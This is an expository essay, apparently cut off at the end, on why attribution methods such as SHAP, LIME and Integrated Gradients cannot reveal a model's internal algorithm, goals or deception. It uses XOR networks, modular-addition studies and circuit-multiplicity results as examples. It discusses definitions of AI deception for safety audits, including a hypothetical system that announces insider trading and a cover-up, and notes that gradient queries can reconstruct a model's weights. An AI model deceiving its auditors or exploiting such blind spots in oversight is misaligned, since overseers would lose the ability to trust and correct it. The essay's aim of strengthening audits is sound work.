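# Why input-feature attributions cannot reveal a model's goals, deception or internal algorithms

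## What input attribution methods compute

Input attribution methods give each part of a model's input a score for its contribution to one output. These parts, called features, can be the columns of a table, the pixels of an image or the words of a text. For example, when a bank's model rejects a loan application, an attribution method might return −0.4 for the applicant's debts and +0.1 for her salary. The best-known methods are LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, all published in 2016 or 2017.

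People who audit AI systems for safety also want to know what procedure a model runs between input and output, what aims its behaviour serves, and whether it is deceiving anyone. Scores over the input mostly cannot answer these questions, mainly because of what they measure, so the formulas come first.

### What the inventors wanted

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME to help people decide whether to trust a single prediction, as a doctor might before acting on it, and whether to trust a model to behave sensibly once deployed. One of the paper's examples was a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of held-out posts right. LIME revealed a fault in the classifier without examining its internals, by giving high scores to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting"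 occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the Atheism class. The classifier's accuracy was 57.3% on a new set of web pages about the two subjects.

Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP at the same university a year later, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They hoped that explanations would give users the right amount of trust and give developers ideas for improving a model. At Google, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced Integrated Gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). They described the purpose of attribution as understanding a network's input-output behaviour, which is a more modest aim than identifying the network's goals.

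### From the gradient to Integrated Gradients

Let $f$ be the model, a function that turns an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ into one number, such as a probability of default. Write $\phi_i$ for the score of feature $i$. The simplest score is the gradient:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The gradient for feature $i$ is the rate at which the output changes as $x_i$ moves very slightly from its actual value while every other feature stays fixed. A gradient of 3 means that a tiny increase in $x_i$ raises the output by about three times the size of that increase.

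The gradient describes the function only right at this input, which is a serious restriction. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example with a single feature, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU is a standard neural network component that turns negative numbers into zero. This function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, even though the feature is the reason the output is 1 rather than 0.

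Notice that the complaint only makes sense by comparison with $x = 0$. People assign blame in this way all the time, as Sundararajan and colleagues remark: they compare what happened with what would have happened had the cause been absent. The plain gradient makes no such comparison. Other methods need a *baseline*, which is the reference input, or distribution of inputs, that stands for absence. With a baseline $x'$ in hand, Integrated Gradients computes

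$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Integrated gradients averages the gradient with respect to feature $i$ along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies the average by the feature's input value minus its baseline value. All the features change together along this line, each in proportion to its total change. The product is the feature's share of the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. For the flat function, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average is ½, so the score is ½ × 2 = 1, the whole change in output. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points approximates the integral.

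The user has to choose the baseline, and that choice can greatly change the attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for object recognition and a vector of zeros for text models. With a black baseline, a pixel that is already black in the photograph has $x_i = x'_i$, so it scores exactly zero however heavily the model relies on it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives a smaller example, the model $f = x_1 x_2$ with input $(1, 1)$. Against the baseline $(0, 0)$, Integrated Gradients gives each feature ½. Against $(1, 0)$, it gives the first feature 0 and the second feature 1. The model, input and output are the same in both cases. Both answers are correct, but the first compares the input with a state where both features are missing, and the second compares it with a state where only the second feature is missing.

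### LIME: fitting a line to altered copies

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) does without gradients and needs only the model's outputs. Take a film review, "a slow but lovely film", that a classifier rates as positive. LIME makes many copies of the review with random words missing, runs the classifier on each, and fits a linear formula that predicts the classifier's output from the words present. Copies that keep more of the original count for more in the fit. In symbols, LIME looks for the weights $w$ that minimise

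$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - w \cdot z'\bigr)^2 + \Omega(w)$$

Here $z$ is an altered copy, and $z'$ is a string of ones and zeros recording which parts of the original it keeps. The factor $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$ shrinks as the distance $D$ between copy and original grows, and $\sigma$ sets how fast. The last term, $\Omega$, is a penalty that keeps the formula short enough to read, for example by allowing at most ten words. The score of a word is its weight $w_i$, which is roughly the difference in output between copies close to the original that have the word and those that lack it.

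With images, the parts are patches of similar pixels, and a missing patch is replaced with grey. Grey therefore serves as a baseline, even if the user doesn't think of it as one. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two limits of the method. If a model labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", no selection of patches will explain the label, because the tint is everywhere. And if the model's output is highly nonlinear even near the input, a linear formula may not fit it. Users can detect this second failure by checking how badly the formula predicts the outputs on the copies.

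### SHAP: averaging over subsets

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) also removes features, but its arithmetic comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players whose contributions depend on who else is playing. In SHAP the features are the players and the model's output is the payoff. Let $F$ be the set of all $d$ features, and let $v(S)$ stand for the output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. Adding feature $i$ to $S$ changes the output by $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$. How large that change is will depend on $S$, so SHAP averages over every possible $S$:

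$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction looks worse than it is. Imagine adding the features one at a time in random order. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. With three features, feature 1 arrives first in a third of the orders and last in another third. In a sixth of them only feature 2 precedes it, and in the remaining sixth only feature 3 does. Its score is therefore

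$$\phi_1 = \tfrac13[v(1) - v(\varnothing)] + \tfrac16[v(12) - v(2)] + \tfrac16[v(13) - v(3)] + \tfrac13[v(123) - v(23)]$$

Twenty features have more than a million subsets, so practical versions use only a sample of them. One of these, Kernel SHAP, fits a weighted linear model as LIME does, but it weights the perturbed copies of the input so that the fitted coefficients equal the Shapley values.

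Most models cannot run with half their inputs missing, so an attribution method has to replace the features it treats as absent. It can take the replacement values from a single baseline input, such as the one Integrated Gradients uses. The interventional version of SHAP instead takes them from randomly drawn training examples and averages the model's outputs. The conditional version averages the outputs over only those examples that match the input on the features present. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in the conditional way and used the interventional way as an approximation. In both versions, the baseline is the model's average output over the data, and the scores add up to the difference between that average and the output for the input being explained.

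The two versions can give very different scores. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives the example of the model $f = y^2$, which ignores its other feature, $x$. Nearly all the data consist of the points $(1, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$ in equal numbers, with an occasional $(5, 5)$. At $(5, 5)$ the output is 25, while the average output is about 2.5. Because $x = 5$ implies $y = 5$ in these data, the conditional version splits the difference of 22.5 evenly and gives $x$ a score of 11.25. In a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten features, the conditional version also gave non-zero scores to the seven unused ones. An auditor checking whether a model ignores a person's sex could easily conclude from such scores that the model uses it when it does not.

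The interventional version gives zero to features the model never uses, whereas the other version can credit them. But the interventional version mixes values from different examples, and some of the mixtures never occur in reality, such as a six-year-old with thirty years of work experience. These are *off-distribution* inputs, meaning they are unlike those in the model's training or test data. The model's outputs on them may be more or less arbitrary, and the interventional attributions depend partly on those outputs.

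Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attribution scores that satisfy three reasonable-sounding conditions, and this theorem has greatly strengthened SHAP's reputation. But Sundararajan and Najmi point out that the theorem takes $v$ as given. Each way of making features absent defines a different $v$, and the scores are unique only for that $v$.

### Completeness, linearity and a case that works

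Two properties recur in the arguments about these methods. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the output minus the average output on the baseline $\mu$:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}[f(X)]$$

When the baseline is a single input $x'$, the right-hand side is $f(x) - f(x')$. Integrated Gradients and SHAP are complete, but the plain gradient is not, as the flat function showed. LIME's scores need not sum to any particular value.

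Completeness fixes only the total of the attributions, so it doesn't guarantee that each one is accurate. Sarpong and Commey note that replacing the straight line in Integrated Gradients with any other smooth path between the same endpoints leaves the total unchanged but can change how it is split among the features. Complete methods also disagree with one another. Suppose the model returns the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is $(0, 0)$ and the input is $(1, 3)$. Integrated Gradients assigns the entire output of 1 to the first feature, because the first feature is always the smaller along the straight line. Shapley values give each feature ½, because neither raises the output on its own. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed Integrated Gradients, acknowledged that a preference between the two is "somewhat subjective".

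*Linearity* has two senses in this literature. For Sundararajan and colleagues, it means that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) instead requires that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature receives the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and the interventional version of SHAP meet both conditions.

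Attribution methods work as intended on the model $f = 3x_1 + 2x_2$. Its output is 5 at the input $(1, 1)$ and 0 at the baseline $(0, 0)$.

- **Gradient.** The slopes are 3 and 2 everywhere, so those are the scores.
- **LIME.** The copies $(1,1)$, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,0)$ give outputs of 5, 3, 2 and 0. With the penalty set aside, the weights 3 and 2 fit all four exactly, however one weights the copies.
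- **SHAP.** For the first feature, ½(3 − 0) + ½(5 − 2) = 3. For the second, ½(2 − 0) + ½(5 − 3) = 2.
- **Integrated Gradients.** The gradient never changes along the path, so the scores are (1 − 0) × 3 = 3 and (1 − 0) × 2 = 2.

All four methods give the same scores, which sum to 5 as completeness requires. These two numbers are enough to calculate the model's output for any input.

The example is neat partly because of the numbers chosen. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that on a linear model the gradient returns the weights, while LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. At the input $(2, 1)$, the gradient still gives 3 and 2, but the others give 6 and 2. The scores can also depend on the baseline. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee derive the SHAP score $w_j(x_j -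 \mathbb{E}[x_j])$, the weight times the feature's distance from its average. If $x_1$ averages 1 in the data, it scores zero at $(1, 1)$ even though it has the larger weight.

A reader who knows the baseline and knows that the model is linear can undo these effects by division. But the reader can't tell from the attributions alone whether the model is linear. For $f = 3x_1^2 + 2x_2^2$ with the same input and baseline, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients again return 3 and 2, yet at $(2, 2)$ this model outputs 20 and the linear one outputs 10.

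The mathematical guarantees for these methods are similarly limited. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) surveys them and notes that they cover linear models and sums of one-feature functions, but not the complex models for which people most want explanations. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) proves that LIME's weights are proportional to the gradient when the model is linear, though poorly chosen settings can make LIME miss important features. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) shows that LIME for tabular data ignores the features that a linear model ignores, but can produce misleading artefacts on models that divide the input space into blocks, as decision trees do.

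### Algorithms, goals and deception

The things a safety auditor looks for need definitions too, and these are less settled than the formulas.

An *internal algorithm* is the sequence of intermediate quantities that a network computes on the way to its output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a network as transforming these quantities, called activations, through a series of steps until it produces an output. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a satisfactory account of such an algorithm has to specify a procedure that tracks the network's internal computation (the "what") and locate that procedure in particular parts of the network (the "where").

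A *goal* is the outcome that a model's behaviour tends towards across many situations, including new ones. It need not involve desires. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) discusses a definition on which behaviour is goal-directed to the extent that one can predict it well by assuming that the system is optimising for something. For example, if a mouse in a maze keeps going to wherever the cheese is, one can predict its movements well by assuming that it seeks cheese. A single run to cheese in the left-hand corner is weak evidence for this, because the mouse may just prefer that corner. Testing which explanation is right requires moving the cheese and seeing where the mouse goes.

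Even then, the evidence can mislead. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which a language-model agent had to reach a target square on grids that varied in size and number of obstacles. The experimenters also altered some of the grids. According to the paper, an agent that keeps missing the target may have the goal but lack the skill to reach it.

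*Deception* is the most contested of the three. The broadest definition in use, from Park and colleagues, is the systematic production of false beliefs in others in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth (reported in Shkolnikov, 2026, *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*). It doesn't require the machine to have beliefs or intentions, which makes it useful for classifying risks. Shkolnikov objects that it is too coarse to explain why a model produced a falsehood. He imagines a system that flips one coin to decide whether to announce that it will trade on inside information, and another to decide whether to announce that it will admit this or cover it up. A quarter of the time, the system announces both a trade and a cover-up. Judged by its outputs alone, it is then deceptive, although nothing in it selects the cover-up for its effect on the listener.

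Narrower definitions of deception require intent. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) requires a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model "itself considers false". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) gives the usual philosophical view, that deception is intentionally causing someone else to form a false belief, and notes that one can say false things in various ways without lying or deceiving. For an audit, the useful definition is output meant to create a belief that the model internally represents as false. A model that gives the wrong capital of Australia because it learned the wrong one has made an error. A model whose activations carry the right answer, but which gives the wrong one because it will mislead, is deceiving. The output may be the same in both cases.

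People tend to use the word "explanation" for answers to three different questions without distinguishing them. Suppose a hiring model rejects a candidate. The first question is which parts of the application mattered to this rejection. The second is how the network arrived at it. The network might have estimated years of experience and checked them against a threshold, or matched the application to others that it resembles. The third is what the model would do with different applications, including kinds it has never been given.

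Attribution scores address the first question, relative to a baseline. The second concerns what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the interpretability gap, the distance between what models do and what people understand about how they do it. Integrated Gradients cannot narrow that gap by itself, because it gives identical scores to any two networks with identical outputs. Its inventors wanted this property and named it implementation invariance. On the third question, Bilodeau and colleagues have proved an impossibility theorem for methods that are both complete and linear. An auditor's questions about goals fall mostly under the third, since a goal concerns what the model does across situations. Deception falls largely under the second, because it depends on what the network represents while it produces the false statement.

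## Why attributions do not identify the algorithm

Sundararajan and colleagues built Integrated Gradients on two axioms. One is implementation invariance, which requires networks with the same output on every input to get the same attribution scores. They saw attribution as dividing credit for an output among the inputs, regardless of how the network is built. They also wanted to keep the scores from depending on where training starts, because many networks have more weights than they need and can reach different sets of weights that produce the same function. A bank, for example, would not want its reasons for refusing a loan to depend on the starting point.

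An auditor who wants to identify a network's algorithm needs scores that differ when the algorithm differs. An implementation-invariant method gives the same scores, for every input and baseline, to any two networks that always produce the same output, even if they compute it through different intermediate quantities. Any rule for inferring the algorithm from these scores must therefore return the same answer for both networks and be wrong about at least one of them, however many scores the auditor collects.

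This argument applies to most popular methods. Gradients, Integrated Gradients, its variants that follow other paths, and LIME are all implementation invariant. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) also lists SHAP and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, as implementation invariant. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that they had not addressed "the logic employed by the network".

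### Two networks that compute XOR

XOR, or "exclusive or", takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Here are two small networks that compute it:

$$A(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

$$B(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

Network A counts the ones in the input. Its first hidden unit holds the count, and its second switches on only when the count is two, which cancels the first. Network B compares the two inputs. One of its hidden units holds the amount by which $x_1$ exceeds $x_2$, and the other holds the amount by which $x_2$ exceeds $x_1$. The Shapley values in the table use the baseline $(0, 0)$.

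| Input | Hidden units of A | Hidden units of B | Output of A | Output of B | Shapley values for A | Shapley values for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| (1, 1) | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

At $(1, 1)$, for example, adding $x_1$ first raises the output from 0 to 1, and adding it second lowers the output from 1 to 0, so its score averages 0. The calculation uses only the outputs at the four inputs, which are the same for A and B. Changing the baseline to the average over the four inputs changes the scores (¼ for each feature where the output is 1, and −¼ for each where it is 0), but they are still the same for both networks. The hidden units, however, differ in two of the four rows.

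But A and B do not compute the same function over all real numbers. At $(0.5, 0.5)$ network A outputs 1 and network B outputs 0, so a method that runs the networks on fractional inputs may separate them. For example, at $(0.5, 0.25)$ the plain gradient is $(1, 1)$ for A and $(1, -1)$ for B.

Integrated Gradients also visits fractional inputs, but whether it separates the networks depends on the baseline. On the way from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, A's output climbs to 1 and falls back to 0, while B's stays at 0 throughout. The climb and the fall cancel, and every score is zero for both networks. From the baseline $(0.5, 0.5)$ to the same input, A's scores are −½ and −½ and B's are still zero. (Network B has a kink along this line. The usual software convention sets the slope of a ReLU at its kink to zero.)

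A method that uses only outputs therefore cannot distinguish two networks that agree on every input it queries. If they agree on every possible input, no choice of queries will distinguish them. If they disagree somewhere, the scores may show it, but only if the method queries inputs where they disagree and does not average out the difference. Even then, the auditor learns only that the two functions differ, and must infer the algorithms by other means. In the XOR case, if real inputs are always 0 or 1, $(0.5, 0.5)$ is off-distribution.

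He, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Same behavior, different mechanism* that one can systematically construct networks that compute the same function but work differently inside. For any recurrent network, in which units feed back into one another, and any delay between input and output, there is a network without feedback that has exactly the same input-output behaviour at that delay. Experiments that only set the input and read the output at that delay therefore give no evidence about which of the two is running, however many one performs. In one such pair, with noisy units, recording a single internal unit for about 17 trials was enough to tell which network was running at odds of 20 to 1.

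### Clocks and pizzas

The XOR networks are hand-made. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied what networks learn through training. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to add two whole numbers modulo 59, so that 58 + 3 = 2. All the networks they compared got every answer right.

Each network turned the numbers into vectors, called embeddings, arranged around circles like the hours on a clock face. Earlier researchers had found an algorithm that adds the two angles, just as a three-hour meeting starting at 10 ends at 1. Zhong and colleagues call this the Clock. It requires multiplying coordinates of one embedding by coordinates of the other. The algorithm they discovered, the Pizza, takes the midpoint between the two embeddings. All pairs of numbers with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre of the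 circle, so the network can find the sum from the line the midpoint is on. This is unreliable when the two numbers lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because the midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the lines meet. The networks compensated by using several circles.

A network outputs a score, called a logit, for each possible answer. To tell the algorithms apart, Zhong and colleagues compared a logit's gradient with respect to the first number's embedding with its gradient with respect to the second's. The two gradients generally differ under the Clock, because each depends on the other number's coordinates, but they match under the Pizza, because only the sum of the embeddings matters. The average similarity was 99.37% in a network whose attention they had held constant, which removed its means of multiplying, and 33.36% in an ordinary network.

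The gradients could distinguish the Clock from the Pizza because the two networks give the same answers but compute different logits. For a single circle of frequency $w$, the Clock's logit for answer $c$ is $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, while the Pizza's has an extra factor of $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$, which shrinks as the two numbers move apart on the circle. The result is therefore consistent with the limit that gradients can't distinguish two implementations of the same function. Zhong and colleagues also took the gradients with respect to the embeddings, which are already inside the network. The network's actual inputs are whole numbers, and there is no gradient with respect to a whole number.

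The researchers used symmetric gradients only to rule out the Clock, and relied on the logits' dependence on $a - b$ as the decisive evidence for the Pizza. They also cut the embeddings down to one circle at a time and found that the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the first network's logits, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. All of these tests required someone to have worked out both formulas beforehand.

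Later work disputes whether these are two algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, studied whole groups of neurons, including those in the networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. In both the "Clock" and "Pizza" networks, the first layer after attention arranged the pairs of numbers on the same disc. When they recomputed the two published measures, neither always separated the two kinds of network, although gradient similarity still differed strongly between them on average. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) likewise finds a single abstract procedure in both, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders.

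I think the dispute is partly about how finely to describe a computation. The networks may follow the same general procedure but differ in the details. An auditor has to decide which level of detail matters before asking whether two models "do the same thing", and attribution scores don't help with that decision.

### Methods that look inside but report on the input

Some attribution methods are not implementation invariant, because they compute scores from a network's internal quantities. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) introduced DeepLIFT, which measures how much each unit's value differs from its value on a reference input and passes credit for the output back through the units. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also passes credit back layer by layer.

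Sundararajan and colleagues regarded this dependence on the implementation as a defect, and gave an example of two networks that agree on every real input:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr)$$

The two networks differ only in that $f$ subtracts 1 after the ReLU on $x_1$, while $g$ subtracts it before. At the input $(3, 1)$, with the baseline $(0, 0)$, Integrated Gradients attributes 1.5 to $x_1$ and −0.5 to $x_2$ in both networks. DeepLIFT gives the same values for $f$, but 2 and −1 for $g$. In $f$, the input to the final ReLU moves from −1 to 1 while its output moves from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT halves the credit there. In $g$, the final ReLU passes on all the credit, and the reduction happens earlier, at the unit that subtracts 1 from $x_1$.

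The scores now depend on how the network works, but an auditor cannot use them to determine which algorithm it runs. The linear model $\tfrac23 x_1 - x_2$, which has no hidden units, would also receive the scores 2 and −1 at this input.

In its basic form, DeepLIFT gives the XOR networks A and B exactly the scores in the table above, even though it has access to their hidden units. At $(1, 1)$ it first assigns credit of +2 and −2 to the two hidden units of A, and 0 and 0 to those of B, which reflects a real difference between the algorithms. It then passes the credit back to the inputs. Each feature of A receives +1 from one hidden unit and −1 from the other, so the contributions cancel and the difference disappears.

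The same loss occurs on a larger scale with images. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) describes an ordinary attribution map as many internal sub-processes laid on top of one another. In its first example, a network estimates people's ages, and the map highlights the eye region for three different faces. The map doesn't show that the network is responding to large irises in a child, visible white of the eye in a young adult, and wrinkles in someone over 60. LRP computes a relevance for every intermediate unit on its way back to the pixels, and Achtibat and colleagues recover some of the lost detail by drawing a separate map for each unit, alongside example images for which that unit mattered most.

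Grad-CAM stops earlier. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the last convolutional layer of an image network, whose channels $A^k$ each respond to some visual pattern at each position. They weight every channel by its average gradient $\alpha_k$ for the class in question, and add the channels up:

$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Bigr)$$

The result is a coarse map, 14 by 14 for some common networks, which is enlarged to cover the image. Combined with a finer-grained method, it helped untrained people pick out the stronger of two networks when both had made the same predictions. But the sum over $k$ discards the information about which channels contributed, so a network that detects a dog by its fur and one that detects it by its ears can produce similar maps if both patterns activate channels in the same part of the image.

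### What carefully chosen inputs can reveal

A defender of attribution can answer that nobody has to stop at a handful of everyday inputs. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, show how much one can learn from gradients at inputs of one's own choosing. They consider a network with a single hidden layer of $h$ ReLU units. Each unit switches on at a flat boundary, and the boundaries divide the space of inputs into cells. Within a cell the function is linear, so its gradient is constant. Their algorithm proceeds as follows:

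1. It draws a random line through the input space and searches along it for two nearby points with different gradients.
2. One unit has very probably switched on or off between those points. The difference between the two gradients is that unit's weights, up to a plus or minus sign.
3. After finding all $h$ units in this way, it solves a set of equations to settle the signs.

This takes on the order of $h \log h$ queries, however many features the input has. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that exploit explanations, Milli and colleagues needed 10 gradient queries to copy a digit-recognition network to 95% accuracy, compared with 1,000 label-only queries.

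This success has a mathematical basis. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, prove that every ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and two units per hidden layer has a whole region of weight settings that are determined by the network's function, except that units can be reordered, or a unit's incoming weights rescaled and its outgoing weights adjusted to compensate. Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2021), in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*, give conditions under which the outputs on only part of the input space are enough to determine the weights in this sense. For such networks, if the architecture is known and any real-valued inputs can be chosen, implementation invariance hides very little about the weights.

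However, Grillo and Montúfar also construct regions of weight settings where the weights can vary without changing the function, even though no unit is superfluous. For networks with one hidden layer, *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) reports a uniqueness proof that excludes the case where two units switch at the same boundary. Network B is excluded because both its units switch at $x_1 = x_2$. Neither XOR network meets the conditions of Milli and colleagues, which require the units' weight vectors to be linearly independent. In A the two vectors are equal, and in B one is the negative of the other.

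I think this reply helps auditors less than it seems to, for two further reasons. First, language models take discrete words as input, so an auditor who wants to use fractional inputs has to work with the embeddings, and is then no longer testing the model from the outside. Second, a successful reconstruction produces a set of weights, which an auditor inside an AI company already has. The difficulty for that auditor is working out what the weights do.

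A weaker version of the reply holds. If an auditor has several candidate algorithms that predict different outputs or gradients at some inputs, attributions at those inputs can eliminate some of the candidates. Zhong and colleagues eliminated the Clock this way. But implementation-invariant scores cannot rule out anything that the outputs themselves could not, because the scores are a function of the outputs. Milli and colleagues show that their gradient-based algorithm also works from outputs alone, though it then needs about $d$ times as many queries for an input with $d$ features, so gradients reduce the number of queries without changing what the search can find.

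### Whether internals settle the question

The other reply is that methods that examine the network's internals may have the same problem. Several algorithms may be compatible with everything one can measure inside the network, just as several can be compatible with the same attribution scores. If so, attribution is no worse than those methods at identifying the algorithm.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* gives the strongest evidence for this objection, again with XOR. It examines a trained network with two hidden layers of three units each, small enough to list the possible circuits, meaning parts of the network that might do the computation. Of these, 85 computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each of the 85 had on average 536 ways to label its units as logic gates that fitted their activations.

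They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for places in the network where each might be running. They tested each placement causally, by replacing the activations of a group of units with those from another input. If the group carries a variable of the algorithm, the output should change as the algorithm predicts. The search found 159 placements that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the second.

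A part of the network counts as a perfect circuit if, run alone, it gives the same outputs as the whole. This is a black-box test of that part, and the XOR table shows how little such a test can distinguish. The 159 placements are harder to dismiss than the perfect circuits because they passed intervention tests. Still, the networks were tiny and had spare capacity, and the number of explanations fell when the experimenters trained a network on up to four tasks at once.

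The results for larger models are mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds that circuits are not unique in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but reports that the structurally different circuits implement identical functions, which would make the problem fairly harmless. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) finds that different defensible choices of analysis produce different circuits, and that the circuits it found are not interchangeable. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

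The objection is right that access to internals doesn't guarantee a unique explanation, but measuring hidden units can still provide strong evidence for distinguishing functionally equivalent networks, while implementation-invariant scores provide none. For example, measuring the hidden units of A and B at $(1, 1)$ is enough to tell counting from comparing. Many questions also don't require a unique explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* itself raises the possibility that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the model.

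He and colleagues studied questions of this kind in seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. They asked whether some set of at most $k$ attention heads, the components that move information between words, is sufficient to carry the answer in more than a given share of cases. Finding one such set establishes the claim even if other circuits also work, so they did not need to identify *the* circuit behind a behaviour. They tested 223 such claims with interventions and confirmed 220, limiting the risk of accepting a false claim to 5%.

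Three models from one family each recalled countries' capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy. The smallest set of attention heads sufficient to carry the answer at the chosen threshold had two heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and three in both the 0.5-billion and 3-billion models. These counts don't identify the procedure the heads use.

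## Why attributions do not reveal goals or behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

The two XOR networks behave the same on every input they would actually receive, so an auditor who cares only about behaviour could ignore their differences. But models that behave differently can also have identical attribution scores.

Suppose a bank's model uses two facts about an applicant. Let $x_1$ be 1 if she has missed a payment and $x_2$ be 1 if her debts are high, and let an output of 1 mean refusal. An AND model refuses when both features are 1, and an OR model refuses when at least one is. For an applicant at $(1, 1)$, both models refuse, and SHAP with the baseline $(0, 0)$ gives each feature ½ in both. SHAP averages each feature's effect on the output over the two orders in which the features can be changed from 0 to 1. The output rises at the second change in the AND model and at the first in the OR model,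 and each feature is changed first in one order and second in the other.

The applicant pays off her debts and applies again, now with input $(1, 0)$. The AND model outputs 0 and accepts her, while the OR model outputs 1 and refuses her again. She could not have predicted from her two scores which decision she would get.

### Scores for pairs of features

One repair is to score the pair as well as its members. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, propose this after remarking that ordinary attributions "don't reveal the logic of the network beyond base feature importance". With two features and the baseline $(0, 0)$, their interaction score at $(1, 1)$ is

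$$I_{12} = f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$$

This is +1 for AND (1 − 0 − 0 + 0) and −1 for OR (1 − 1 − 1 + 0). A positive score means the features do more together than separately, and a negative score means they partly duplicate each other. Each single-feature score becomes the effect of adding that feature alone to the baseline, which is 0 for AND and 1 for OR. The three scores still sum to 1 in both models.

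The repair works here because a model with two binary features has only four outputs, one for each possible input. Given the output at the baseline, the three scores determine the other three outputs. A model with $d$ binary features has $2^d$ outputs, and a list of pair scores does not determine them all when $d > 2$.

Even the pair scores take a lot of computation, because the exact formula averages over every subset of the remaining features. Dhamdhere and colleagues save time by first selecting features with high ordinary attributions and then computing interactions among those. This can discard features that interact strongly. At $(1, 1)$, both features of XOR have an attribution of zero, although their interaction score is −2. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) shows that the interaction method Integrated Hessians distinguishes $(1, 1)$ from $(0, 0)$ in a trained XOR network, whereas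 Integrated Gradients gives both inputs the same scores.

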